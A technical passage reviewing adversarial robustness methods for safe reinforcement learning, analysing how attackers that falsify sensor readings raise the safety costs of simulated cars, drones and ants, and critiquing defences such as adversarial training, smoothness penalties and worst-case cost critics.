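The practical MC attacker compares the values in the middle column. It rates x at 1 and y at 0, so it picks x and causes a cost of 1. This is within the policy's budget of 2, so λ falls during training and nothing pushes the policy to change. A far-sighted attacker compares the values in the last column, picks y, and causes a cost of 10, five times the budget.

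(The practical attacker is perfectly able to cause the cost of 10 once the policy has reached the second state, because no later attacks remain for it to overlook. It just never leads the policy there.)

On the road, y might be a reading that makes the car drift towards the boundary, and the car can then steer back only if its later readings are accurate. The more easily a policy recovers on accurate readings, the less a short-sighted attacker will value such a position, even if later attacks would prevent that recovery.

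The appendix proof in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* doesn't account for this difference. It defines the MC attacker by the practical formula, which uses the critic of the unattacked policy, but then treats that attacker as if it maximized cost under continued attack. In the example, the first definition gives a cost of 1 and the second gives 10. The guarantee holds for the ideal attacker, but the proof doesn't extend it to the attacker Liu and colleagues train against.

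On Circle, the car trained against the MC attack had an average cost of 1.4 under MC but 9.0 under the MR attack at the same radius, so MC did not maximize cost.

### Giving the critic the later attacks

The most direct fix is to draw the next action a′ in the critic's target from π∘ν instead of π. The critic then estimates cost under continued attack. In the example, its estimate for the state after y becomes 10, because even the short-sighted attacker causes that cost in that state. At the next update, the attacker compares 10 with 1 and switches to y.

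This is policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method, with the attacker as the learner. It alternates between estimating the current attacker's value and using that estimate to improve the attacker. For a fixed policy with finitely many states and false readings, it converges to the true maximizer if the estimates are exact. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) defines its attacker's critic this way, but only for reward.

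The repair has two practical difficulties. First, the critic needs data from the state after y, but the short-sighted attacker avoids that state, so the data would have to come from early exploration or random perturbations. Second, computing a′ requires a separate attack on s′ for every stored step the critic trains on, in addition to the attacks during data collection.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

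In 2021, Zhang and colleagues had already used a different method for ordinary reinforcement learning. They train a neural network with PPO to act as the attacker. It takes the true state as input and outputs a perturbation, which the algorithm clips to the allowed set. Its reward at each step is the negative of the victim's reward. Because the attacker trains on whole episodes and attacks throughout them, it learns to account for its own later attacks. A constrained version would reward the attacker with the victim's cost. In the two-step example, it would try both readings, receive 1 for x and 10 for y, and learn to prefer y.

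Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) trains a defence by updating the policy once while the attacker stays fixed, then updating the attacker once while the policy stays fixed, and repeating.

They compared the learned attacker with an older attack that follows the gradient of a critic, as MC does, but aims to lower reward. An undefended four-legged robot, Ant, earned a reward of 5,687 without an attack, 4,934 under the older attack and −872 under the learned attacker. The negative reward means that it moved away from its goal. Training against the older attack also worked poorly. The table gives each policy's reward under the strongest of six kinds of attack, and each entry is for the median policy of 21 training runs.

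| Robot | Undefended | Trained on critic attack | Trained on learned attacker | Trained on learned attacker, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 291 | 976 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 733 | 2,213 | 3,219 |
| Ant | −872 | −672 | 33 | 716 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | 447 | 2,170 | 2,485 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, training on the critic attack made the policy perform worse than no defence. Training on the learned attacker gave better results on all four robots, though on Ant the improvement without memory was small compared with the undefended robot's unattacked score of 5,687.

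These results concern reward, so they don't show that training against MC is equally weak. MC already brought the undefended car's cost close to the maximum on Run, though a learned attacker would have more room to raise cost on Circle. A learned attacker isn't guaranteed to find the maximum either. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks because their attacker is a neural network, and they reported its strongest result over several training settings.

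The last column of the table points to a separate limit on what any of these defences can achieve. Under a fixed attacker, the policy no longer observes the true state, so its task becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, where the current observation leaves out information the policy needs. The best policy for such a task generally uses past observations and actions as well. For example, if a car has been accelerating for ten steps but its speed reading hasn't risen, that history is a reason to distrust the reading.

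Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on a small grid with a goal and several traps. The attacker could make the agent's position appear one cell away from the truth. This repeatedly sent a policy that was optimal on accurate readings into a trap. A policy with eight internal memory states, computed for the same attacker, reached the goal almost as well as if there were no attack.

The robot policies used a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Without adversarial training, this memory gave little or no protection, and rewards under the strongest attack were −513 for Ant and −886 for HalfCheetah. Liu and colleagues' policies choose each action from the current observation alone, so their work does not test whether memory would reduce safety cost under attack.

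### Training against several attackers

MC and MR rely on different critics, which make different mistakes, so a policy trained against both might have fewer weaknesses than one trained against only one of them. Liu and colleagues train each policy against one of the two and use their mixed attackers only for testing. *TCRL* uses their MC-trained version as a baseline. Neither study trains a constrained policy against several attackers.

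Mixing MC and MR episodes under a single multiplier can hide a constraint violation under one of the attackers. Suppose half the training episodes use each attacker and the multiplier tracks the average cost. A policy with a cost of 1 under MC and 9 under MR averages 5, so with a budget of 5 the multiplier stops rising even though the policy exceeds the budget under MR. A sounder design would give each attacker its own constraint and multiplier, or would use whichever attacker currently causes more cost. Either design would need enough episodes under each attacker to measure its cost separately.

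*TCRL* objects more generally to training against any particular attacker. It argues that real adversaries don't train alongside the policy, so a policy that has adapted to one attack strategy may still break its constraint under another. In principle, the MC guarantee answers this objection, since a policy within budget under the true maximizer would also be within budget under any other attacker. The objection still holds because the attacker used in practice is not the true maximizer. Training against more attackers would narrow the gap but not close it, because the policy would be safe only against the strongest attack that any of them had found.

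### Computing expense and off-policy training

The gradient attackers need no extra interaction with the environment, but they do need a lot of computation because they run a search at every step. Training takes 4 million steps for the car on Run (100 iterations of 40,000) and 64 million for the ant on Circle (800 iterations of 80,000). At 10 milliseconds per search, the upper end of what Liu and colleagues report, the searches alone would take about 11 hours of processor time for the car and just over 7 days for the ant. Their training ran on four processors and took between 4 hours for the car on Run and 7 days for the ant on Circle. They don't say how much of that time the attacks took, but they list the heavy computation of attacking the policy during data collection as a limitation, along with possible instability on complex, high-dimensional problems.

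A learned attacker, by contrast, produces each false reading quickly, with one pass through a network, but needs its own episodes to learn from. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, estimate that alternating training doubles the number of environment steps. This makes simulator runs longer, and on a physical robot it would double the amount of driving under attack.

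One way to reduce the driving needed for training is to reuse old data. PPO is on-policy, so it discards each batch after updating the policy. Off-policy algorithms learn from stored steps and usually need far fewer new ones. They are hard to combine with a learned attacker, because the attacker has to learn from episodes of a fixed policy and an off-policy algorithm keeps changing the policy. Liu and colleagues say their method should work with any on-policy constrained algorithm, and they also apply it to FOCOPS. They leave off-policy algorithms to future work.

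Nakanishi and colleagues solve the problem for reward without training the attacker separately. Their attacker receives the negative of the policy's reward. They prove that, for a fixed policy, a state's value to the worst-case attacker is therefore the negative of its value to the policy under that attacker, so one critic can estimate both values. The critic's target is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state under the worst attack there, so it includes later attacks and avoids the short-sightedness of the practical MC formula. The algorithm derives the attacker directly from the critic, without additional environment steps.

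This method uses a "soft" attacker, which chooses a probability distribution over false readings rather than the single worst reading. Its objective penalizes departures from a uniform distribution over the allowed set. The attacker behaves like random noise when the penalty is large and approaches the worst case as the penalty shrinks.

The method has no cost constraint, and adding one would take more than a second critic. An MC attacker could use the cost critic directly, since both concern cost under attack. But the reward critic would have to estimate reward under the same attacker, which is no longer the worst case for reward, so the symmetry between attacker and policy would hold only for cost. Robust PPO-Lagrangian also updates the multiplier λ using the violations that the simulator counts in attacked episodes. If the training episodes ran without attacks, λ would have to be updated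 from the critic's estimate of the attacked cost, and an underestimate would relax the constraint without any measured violation to correct it.

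## Smoothing the policy and the cost critic

A false reading does harm only if the policy reacts to it. Smoothness regularization therefore trains the policy to react less. The training episodes use accurate readings, and the algorithm adds a penalty wherever the policy would act differently on a perturbed one. Liu and colleagues tested a constrained version, SA-PPOL, as a rival to adversarial training. (SA stands for "state-adversarial".)

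### One training iteration

1. The policy drives on accurate readings, and the algorithm records the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. For each recorded state s, an attacker searches the perturbation set for a false reading s̃. The standard version uses the MAD attacker, while SA-PPOL(MC) and SA-PPOL(MR) use the attackers guided by the critics.
3. The algorithm computes the usual PPO-Lagrangian loss at the true states and adds β × KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|s̃)), where β is a fixed weight.
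4. It adjusts the policy to reduce the total. For the car it takes 80 such optimization steps, all with the same false readings, before it collects new episodes.

The penalty holds the action distribution at the true state fixed and pulls the distribution at the false reading towards it. For example, if the average throttle is 0.2 at a true reading of 0.98 and 0.5 at a false reading of 0.93, the penalty pulls the 0.5 towards 0.2.

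If the bell curve over actions has a width σ of 0.2, the penalty in this example is ½ × (0.3/0.2)² = 1.125. Doubling σ would cut it to 0.28 without making the average throttle any less sensitive to the reading. Liu and colleagues' policies learn σ, so the penalty could fall during training partly because the actions become noisier.

### What the penalty leaves out

In adversarial training, the car acts on the false reading, and the algorithm learns from the resulting cost. In SA-PPOL, the car never acts on the false reading during training, so neither the recorded costs nor the multiplier λ reflects how it would drive under attack.

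Like the MAD attacker, the penalty also ignores the direction of a change, so braking counts as much as accelerating.

Small reactions can also add up over many steps. Suppose a car without friction changes its speed at each step by k × (0.98 − reading), the speed limit is 1.00, and an attacker subtracts 0.05 from every reading. If k is 0.5, the first attacked step raises the true speed from 0.98 to 1.005, over the limit. If training reduces k to 0.05, the first step raises it only to 0.9825, and the KL penalty is 100 times smaller. But the speed keeps rising towards 1.03 and passes the limit on the tenth step. In an episode of 200 steps, the cost falls only from 200 to 191.

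Adversarial training could solve this problem by lowering the target speed, as in the earlier speeding example. The smoothness penalty doesn't favor a lower target, because lowering it doesn't change how strongly the car reacts to an error.

### Where the penalty came from

Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced the penalty in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) to protect reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. They had found that simple adversarial training made learning unstable in most environments or gave little protection against strong attacks.

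Zhang and colleagues proved that the reward a policy can lose to the strongest attacker is at most a constant α times the largest total variation distance that any allowed perturbation causes between the policy's original and perturbed action distributions. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It is hard to compute for most distributions, but it is never more than √(KL/2), so the method penalizes the KL divergence instead. They applied the penalty to PPO and two other algorithms and reported much better rewards under attack.

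They also gave a three-state example in which the best policy for accurate observations earned nothing under attack. A policy that chose actions at random in every state still earned some reward, because its actions did not depend on what it observed. This is the extreme case of smoothing, in which the attacker cannot influence the policy but the policy also gains nothing from accurate observations.

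Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, revisited the theory and found a missing factor in the constant α. Correcting it raises α only slightly, from 19,802 to 20,000 when γ = 0.99 and the maximum reward is 1. They also replaced the largest distance over all states with the average over the states the policy visits, which is what the algorithm penalizes.

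They then derived similar bounds for two other methods of defending reward, Radial and WocaR-RL, and both bounds contain the same distance term. This helps explain why adding the KL penalty improves those methods. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, WocaR-RL alone earned a reward of −89 under the strongest attack, while WocaR-RL with the penalty earned 4,397.

### Letting the weight adapt

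The weight β balances reward against smoothness, and researchers usually choose it by trying several values. Andam and colleagues point out that a fixed weight is equivalent to a Lagrange multiplier that never changes. They replace it with one that adapts, much as λ does in PPO-Lagrangian. The designer specifies how much reward the policy may lose to an attack, for example 20%. The weight rises when the estimated loss exceeds that tolerance and falls when it doesn't.

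They tested each method against 2,328 attackers on each robot. The table gives rewards for the KL penalty with either a fixed or an adaptive weight.

| Robot | Unattacked, fixed | Unattacked, adaptive | Strongest attack, fixed | Strongest attack, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 | 4,983 | 3,796 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | 3,555 | 2,276 | 1,129 | 1,074 |
| Walker2d | 6,129 | 5,763 | 401 | 3,866 |

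The adaptive weight helped a lot on two robots but worsened performance on Hopper with and without an attack. Rewards on Walker2d varied widely between episodes. Andam and colleagues searched over settings and selected each reported policy for its performance under attack, so an ordinary training run might do worse.

These experiments did not include a safety cost. In a constrained version, one multiplier would enforce the cost budget and another would enforce smoothness. Limiting the loss of reward wouldn't be enough, because the most dangerous attacks on a constrained policy often raise reward.

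### Two ways to limit the estimated cost

Let μ(s) be the policy's average action in state s. Two numbers limit how far the MC attacker can raise the cost critic's estimate Q_c:

- K_π is the most that the average action can change per unit of change in the observation.
- K_Q is the most that the critic's estimate can change per unit of change in the action.

A false reading within ε of the true one changes the average action by at most K_π × ε, so

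Q_c(s, μ(s̃)) − Q_c(s, μ(s)) ≤ K_Q × K_π × ε.

(The same limit holds when the policy draws its actions from a bell curve of constant width. Each possible draw at s has a counterpart at s̃ that lies equally far from its own average, so the two draws differ by exactly the difference between the averages.)

If K_π is 5, K_Q is 40 and ε is 0.05, the attacker can change the throttle by at most 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 and the estimated cost by at most 40 × 0.25 = 10. Halving either K_π or K_Q reduces the maximum change in estimated cost to 5.

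*Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) describes L2C2, a method that targets K_π more directly than the KL penalty does. It divides the change in the policy's output by the distance between two nearby observations and penalizes the largest ratio. The neighbourhood it searches grows with the distance the state moves in one step. L2C2 is meant to stop ordinary sensor noise from making a robot jitter. Errors in a value estimate can also push a policy towards extreme actions, and the penalty limits how abruptly those actions can change.

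Smoothing need not reduce reward much if the task itself is smooth. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) proves that smooth environments have smooth policies that are close to optimal. A speed limit breaks this assumption because the safety cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the limit. The best policy may have to react sharply there, which smoothing discourages.

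### Why a smoother critic may not be safer

Reducing K_π makes the car's real actions steadier, whereas reducing K_Q by flattening the learned critic changes only the estimated cost. In the example above, suppose the true future cost also rises by 40 per unit of throttle. If training flattens the critic's slope from 40 to 4, the estimated cost increase under attack falls from 10 to 1. The attacker can still change the throttle by 0.25, so the true cost still rises by 10.

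In Liu and colleagues' adversarial training algorithm, only the attacker uses Q_c, so flattening this critic would affect the policy only by changing the attacks it trains against. Weaker attacks during training could leave the policy less safe. In algorithms that improve the policy by following the critic's gradient, smoothing the critic could directly improve or worsen the policy's behaviour.

Smoothing the cost critic could also distort an evaluation. If the defender tests the policy with an MC attacker that uses the same critic, the measured cost may fall because the smoothed critic no longer guides the attack. A fair test would include an attacker with its own critic, or one that needs no critic.

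However, some smoothing may make an attacker stronger. A critic trained on limited data can have small ripples from fitting errors, which send the attacker's gradient search in useless directions. Zhang and colleagues found that the critic from the policy's own training was often a poor guide. Their "robust Sarsa" attack trains a separate critic to avoid sharp changes in its output when the action changes slightly. Whether smoothing helps or hinders an attacker thus depends on whether it removes the fitting errors or the critic's real slope.

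Smoothing the cost critic seems to be untested as a defence against observation attacks. The closest methods have other purposes:

- *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (2024) adds the size of the critic's gradient to its training loss. It aims to protect a policy when the environment's dynamics change, and the sensor readings stay accurate.
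- Target policy smoothing slightly perturbs the next action when computing the critic's training target, so that similar actions receive similar values. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this as an indirect way to limit the critic's slope and reduce overfitting.

A steep critic may also be correct. *Smooth Imitation Learning via Smooth Costs and Smooth Policies* (2021) proves that the best achievable future cost changes by at most L_c/(1 − γL_p) per unit of change in the state or action. L_c bounds how fast the immediate cost changes, and L_p bounds how fast the environment's transitions change. With L_c = 1, L_p = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 9.2. The theorem requires γL_p < 1, so it gives no bound if small differences grow quickly from step to step. It also requires a smooth cost, but the costs in the Run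 and Circle tasks jump. Near the speed limit, an accurate cost critic may have to be steep, and a smooth one would be wrong on one side or the other.

A designer could instead smooth the cost signal. For example, the training cost could rise steadily from 0 at a speed of 0.90 to 1 at the limit of 1.00. This training cost would never be lower than the real cost, so a critic that fitted it well would err towards caution. The car would probably drive more slowly, as with any wider safety margin.

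### What the cost bounds can certify

Liu and colleagues prove two limits on the cost an attacker can cause. Both assume the policy is L-Lipschitz, meaning the total variation distance between its action distributions at two observations is at most L times the distance between the observations. C_m is the largest cost of a single step, and p_s is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state directly from s.

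If the attacker falsifies one reading, in state s, the expected future cost rises by at most

2Lε (p_s C_m + γC_m/(1 − γ)).

If it falsifies every reading in the episode, a policy that meets its budget κ without an attack has an expected cost of at most

κ + 2LεC_m (1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²) (max p_s + γ/(1 − γ)).

With L = 1, ε = 0.05, p_s = 0.1 in every state, C_m = 1 and γ = 0.99, the one-step bound is 0.1 × (0.1 + 99) = 9.91. The episode bound is κ + 0.1 × 2,080 × 99.1, or about κ + 20,600. A policy that incurred the maximum cost at every step forever would have a total discounted cost of only 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the episode bound is true but doesn't narrow the range of possible costs.

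The one-step limit is loose because it assumes that a changed action could lead to the maximum cost on every later step. That assumption contributes the 99, while the immediate risk p_s contributes only 0.1. Even reducing p_s from 1 to 0 would lower the one-step limit only from 10.0 to 9.9, although Liu and colleagues read p_s as a reason to keep a safe distance from unsafe states. The bound for the episode is 2,080 times the one-step limit.

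A tighter analysis helps only a little. The corrected bound of Andam and colleagues, applied to cost instead of reward, limits the rise to 20,000 × 0.05 = 1,000. Directly comparing an attacked car with an unattacked car that starts in the same state gives a tighter bound. If their action distributions differ by at most 0.05 in total variation, the random draws can be paired so that the cars take the same action with a probability of at least 95%. Their costs can differ only after their actions have differed, and adding up the discounted probabilities that this has happened limits the rise in cost to 84.

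That is below 100 but still far above a budget of 5, because the attacker acts at every step and a 5% chance of a different action at each step soon makes at least one different action nearly certain. To certify a rise of at most 5 by this argument, the policy would need an L of about 0.01. With one action dimension, the average action could then move by only about a thousandth of the bell curve's width across the whole perturbation radius, so the policy would hardly respond to its sensors.

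L is also hard to find. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that computing an exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. An estimate from sampled observations can be too small because the samples may miss the steepest part of the policy. Andam and colleagues use convex relaxation, which computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on a network's output for all readings in the perturbation set. This removes the need for a single L, but the cost bounds are still loose.

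Liu and colleagues call their bounds tight because the extra cost goes to zero when ε or L does. This shows only that the bounds are exact when the attacker has no influence. The bounds correctly imply that a smoother policy or a smaller radius lowers the worst-case limit, but they can't be used to certify that a practical policy is safe or to predict which of two policies will have the lower safety cost under attack.

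### SA-PPOL under attack

In 2023, Liu and colleagues compared three versions of the penalty, each with the attacker that supplies its false readings. Each cell gives the average cost under MC, then under MR; the cost budget is 5. "Failed" marks policies below the 30% reward threshold.

| Robot and task | Undefended | MAD penalty | MC penalty | MR penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 184.0 / 184.1 | 13.8 / 11.8 | 3.3 / 2.7 | 25.7 / 24.3 |
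| Drone, Run | 79.0 / 78.8 | 52.4 / 42.8 | 23.0 / 21.5 | Failed |
| Ant, Run | 65.6 / 120.7 | 70.5 / 122.7 | 34.3 / 38.5 | Failed |
| Car, Circle | 38.6 / 89.2 | 126.3 / 94.2 | 91.1 / 87.6 | 99.3 / 83.9 |
| Drone, Circle | 24.1 / 20.0 | 72.8 / 20.4 | 54.7 / 36.7 | 51.8 / 52.4 |
| Ant, Circle | 67.4 / 80.6 | 76.5 / 82.2 | Failed | Failed |

The car trained with the MC penalty on Run was the only defended policy that met the budget under both attacks without failing at the task. When trained with the MR penalty instead, the car had an average cost of 25.7 under the MC attack, with a standard deviation of 51.5. These figures are consistent with one of the five training runs having a cost of about 129 and the other four having almost none.

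The penalty seems to have reduced the car's reaction to the attack on Run, where reward mainly measures distance covered. The MC attack added 64 to the undefended car's reward, but only 32 with the MAD penalty and 16 with the MC penalty. With adversarial training against MC, the attack still added 47, but the car started from a lower speed and stayed within the limit.

The Run task probably suits smoothing. If the policy commands a wheel speed directly, a car on a straight road can hold a steady speed with nearly the same command at every step. On Circle, the car has to turn back before it leaves the safe zone, so its steering must depend on its position. The ant needs to coordinate its legs on both tasks, and the MAD penalty didn't reduce its cost under MC or MR on either task.

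On Circle, the MAD penalty more than tripled the car's cost under MC, from 38.6 to 126.3. Part of the increase may be due to MC finding stronger attacks, since it had missed much stronger ones on the undefended car. A smoother policy may be easier to search because the gradient changes less between nearby readings. But the penalty didn't make the car safer under MR either. The drone's reward on Circle under MC was 339 with the MAD penalty and 153 without it, which suggests that it stayed in the air longer with the penalty. The extra time to violate the constraint may explain some of its higher cost.

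The MAD penalty didn't reliably protect the robots even against MAD attacks. Under these attacks, it raised the average cost from 4.9 to 17.4 for the car on Circle and from 48.3 to 56.9 for the drone on Run, though it lowered the cost from 42.0 to 23.6 for the drone on Circle. *TCRL* similarly warns that smoothness penalties in general may not reliably improve worst-case performance in continuous control, though it acknowledges that they verifiably improved policies with discrete actions on several Atari games.

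### Why some policies learned nothing

All four failures occurred with the MC or MR penalty. In three of them (the drone on Run, and the ant on Circle with each penalty), the robot earned a reward below 1 and incurred no cost. In the fourth, the ant on Run with the MR penalty earned a reward of 114, compared with 703 for the undefended ant. It was also unsafe, because its cost without an attack was 6.6, which exceeded the budget.

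Liu and colleagues blame the direction in which the penalty changes the policy. It makes the more rewarding action at the MR attacker's false reading match the less rewarding action at the true state.

Suppose early in training the car has learned to use a throttle of 0.6 at a reading of 0.50, but still uses 0.4 at 0.52. When the true speed is 0.52, the MR attacker picks 0.50, because more throttle earns more reward. The penalty pulls the throttle at 0.50 down to 0.4 and undoes what the car has just learned. The penalty never pulls the throttle up at any state, because the MR attacker never picks a less rewarding observation.

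The MC attacker can cause the same problem, since unsafe actions often earn more reward on these tasks. The MAD attacker picks the largest difference in either direction, so its penalty raises the throttle at some readings and lowers it at others. This explanation fits the pattern of failures, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it separately. It is also incomplete, because the car learned to drive on both tasks with all three penalties.

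The adaptive weight of Andam and colleagues might prevent some of these failures. A robot that does nothing does not react to false readings, so it easily meets a limit on how much an attack may change its performance. The adaptive weight would then fall and leave the policy freer to learn, whereas a fixed β keeps penalizing each new action that differs from those taken on similar observations.

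## Training on an estimate of worst-case cost

Smoothing limits how far a false reading can change an action, but the resulting harm also depends on where the robot is. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both are safe when readings are accurate, but near the bomb a slight change of direction can be fatal. The paper's method, WocaR-RL, trains an extra critic to estimate the lowest return the policy could get from each state if an attacker could falsify every later reading. The policy learns to avoid states where this estimate is low.

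During training, WocaR-RL works out which actions a false reading could provoke and assumes the worst of them will happen, so it doesn't need actual false readings. The method protects only reward, but *TCRL* adapts it to safety cost.

### The reward-only version

The PPO version of WocaR-RL adds the worst-case critic's estimate, multiplied by a weight, to the usual score for each action. A larger weight increases reward under attack but reduces it when there is no attack. Like SA-PPOL, the algorithm also penalizes the policy for reacting to false readings, but it does so more heavily in states where the choice of action matters most.

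Liang and colleagues tested this method against PA-AD, the strongest learned attacker in their comparison. The simulated ant received a reward of 3,164, compared with −2,580 for an undefended ant and 2,986 for one trained in alternation with PA-AD. The improvement over alternating training is small relative to the spread between episodes. The method more clearly reduced the training data needed, from 10 million steps to 7.5 million for the ant and from 5 million to 2 million for Hopper.

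They also compared the critic's estimates with the reward the policy earned under PA-AD. The two rose together during training, though on different scales because the algorithm normalizes rewards. A difference in scale does little harm if the critic only has to rank actions, but it matters for a constrained policy because the algorithm compares the estimated cost with a fixed budget.

### The worst-case cost critic

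Let Ω(s) be the set of reachable actions in state s, meaning every action π(s̃) that the policy would take on some allowed reading s̃ in B(s). (The policy here is deterministic and always takes the action at the centre of its bell curve.) The worst-case cost operator Γ takes any guess Q at future cost and replaces it with

(ΓQ)(s,a) = the expected value of c + γ × max over a′ in Ω(s′) of Q(s′,a′),

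where s′ is the next state. An ordinary cost critic uses the action the policy would take on an accurate reading of s′. This one uses the costliest action that any allowed reading of s′ could provoke.

Repeating the operation makes any initial guess converge to the cost under the strongest attacker. The earlier contraction argument assumed a fixed attacker, but it still holds when a maximum over actions replaces that attacker, because taking the maximum over the same actions never increases the largest difference between two guesses.

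Because the operator assumes that the attacks continue, it also avoids the short-sightedness of the practical MC attacker.

The critic has to learn the cost of later attacks from recorded steps. If a car never exceeds a speed of 0.98 during training, no recorded step includes the cost of driving at 1.03, so the critic has to extrapolate. *TCRL* describes training on attacked episodes, but its pseudocode runs the current policy in the task without producing any false readings.

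### Finding the reachable actions

A neural network's exact set of outputs over a range of inputs is hard to compute, so both methods bound the outputs by convex relaxation, as Andam and colleagues do. Interval bound propagation, the form of convex relaxation that takes the least computation, passes a lower and an upper limit through the network one layer at a time.

Suppose the true speed is 0.98 and ε is 0.05, so the reading r lies between 0.93 and 1.03. A small network computes two hidden values, h₁ = 10(r − 0.9) and h₂ = 8(r − 0.9), and sets the throttle to 0.5 − h₁ + h₂.

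- The limits on h₁ are 0.30 and 1.30.
- The limits on h₂ are 0.24 and 1.04.
- The lowest possible throttle is therefore 0.5 − 1.30 + 0.24 = −0.56, and the highest is 0.5 − 0.30 + 1.04 = 1.24.

The throttle simplifies to 0.5 − 2(r − 0.9), which ranges from 0.24 to 0.44. The interval is nine times too wide because it combines the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂, although both depend on the same reading. With several action coordinates, the method also allows combinations that no single reading could produce, such as full throttle with a sharp left turn. WocaR-RL uses a tighter relaxation that reduces the excess width.

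The limits therefore enclose every reachable action and some unreachable ones. Taking the minimum reward over this larger set gives a lower bound on the true worst-case reward, and taking the maximum cost gives an upper bound on the true worst-case cost. *TCRL* incorrectly calls the cost estimate a lower bound.

An upper bound is cautious, but the overestimate can build up over an episode. If the unreachable actions raise the maximum by 0.1 in every state and γ is 0.99, the estimated total can be too high by 0.99 × 0.1/0.01 = 9.9. With a budget of 5, the multiplier λ would then keep rising even for a policy that was safe under every allowed attack.

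WocaR-RL finds the worst action within those limits with 50 steps of gradient descent on the critic, which takes 18% of its training time.

### One update, and an error in the printed loss

Suppose a recorded step has a cost of 0, and the critic currently estimates a future cost of 8 for it. In the next state, false readings can move the throttle anywhere between 0.10 and 0.40. The critic's training target depends on which throttle the algorithm assumes:

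| Assumed next action | Estimated cost of that action | Target with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Response to an accurate reading (0.25) | 5 | 4.95 |
| Costliest reachable action (0.40) | 12 | 11.88 |
| Cheapest reachable action (0.10) | 2 | 1.98 |

The worst-case operator gives 11.88, so training should raise the estimate from 8 towards that value.

*TCRL* defines the operator with a maximum, as above, but its loss for training the critic takes a minimum. With that loss, the target would be 1.98 and the estimate would fall. The proof in the appendix also uses a minimum, but over reward instead of cost, so it doesn't justify the one in the loss. That proof follows the WocaR-RL proof almost line by line. A minimum is correct for reward, where the worst case is the lowest value, and the minimum in the critic loss was probably carried over from there by mistake.

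The method needs the maximum, and the theorem still holds with it because the contraction argument works for both the maximum and the minimum. A critic trained on the minimum would estimate cost as if every later false reading helped the policy. *TCRL* then takes a maximum over the first action and compares the result with the budget, so the estimate would describe one harmful reading followed by helpful ones. A dangerous policy could appear to be within budget, and λ would fall. The pseudocode says only to select the "worst action", so it is unclear which version the experiments used.

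### Attacks tied from one step to the next

The attackers described so far can choose each perturbation independently, such as by lowering a speed reading at one step and raising it at the next. Real disturbances often change more gradually. *TCRL* gives the example of a laser that slowly brightens in a car's camera.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, defined an attacker with this restriction. If p_t is the perturbation at step t, it must satisfy two conditions:

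‖p_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖p_t − p_{t−1}‖ ≤ ε̄.

They usually set ε̄ to ε/5. With ε = 0.05, an attacker then needs ten steps to go from lowering the speed reading by 0.05 to raising it by 0.05. If ε̄ is 2ε or more, the attacker can cross the whole allowed range in one step, so the restriction has no effect.

In their 2023 experiments, Liang and colleagues found that tightening the restriction on their learned attacker to about 0.02 made it more damaging to WocaR-RL. They suggest that the smaller range makes strong attacks easier to find. An ideal attacker can't benefit from having fewer choices, so if they are right, the unrestricted attacker had missed those attacks.

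*TCRL* lets the limit on changes grow during the episode:

ε̄_t = ε̄_{t−1} + α‖p_{t−1}‖, with α between 0 and 1.

Suppose ε is 0.05, the limit starts at 0.01, α is 0.1, and the attacker lowers the speed reading as fast as it can. The perturbation grows from 0.010 to 0.021, 0.034 and then 0.050, its maximum. The limit then rises by 0.005 per step and exceeds 0.10, which is 2ε, at step 21. For the rest of a 200-step episode, the attacker can choose any reading within ε, so the coupling matters here only in the first tenth of the episode.

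(*TCRL* also prints a search formula that confines the perturbation itself to ε̄_t instead of its change from the previous step. That would be a different attacker, whose radius could eventually exceed ε unless something else capped it. The experimental section says that all the attackers share the same perturbation set.)

### The critic does not represent the coupling

*TCRL* builds Ω(s) from all readings within ε of the true state, although it presents its critic as accounting for temporally coupled attacks. The critic takes only the state and the action as inputs. To represent the coupling, it would also need the previous perturbation and the current limit ε̄_t, because these determine which false readings the attacker can choose next.

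This omission makes the critic's estimate more conservative, because the estimate may include sudden reversals that a coupled attacker could not make. Every coupled attack within ε is also an ordinary attack within ε, so an accurate estimate covers both. *TCRL* should likewise protect against MC attacks, since they stay within the same radius.

### The two reward constraints

*TCRL* adds two constraints on the rewards the policy receives, each with its own multiplier.

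The first limits autocorrelation, which measures how closely the reward at one step is related to the rewards at earlier steps. *TCRL* requires the average size of these correlations over a recent window to stay below a threshold. The stated purpose is to stop an attacker from using past rewards to predict future ones. But the attacker in the experiments chooses its perturbations with critics evaluated at the current state, so it isn't clear how the constraint would hinder it. The constraint might still help by encouraging quick recovery, since a car's rewards will be less correlated over time if it soon returns to its usual speed after an attack slows it down.

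The second constraint concerns entropy, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. The algorithm sorts recent rewards into bins, computes the share p_i in each bin, and calculates

H_t = −Σ p_i log p_i.

It then limits the change in entropy from H_{t−1} to H_t. If ten recent rewards all fall in one bin, the entropy is 0. If a reward in another bin replaces one of them, the entropy rises to 0.33, and a strict threshold would penalize that increase.

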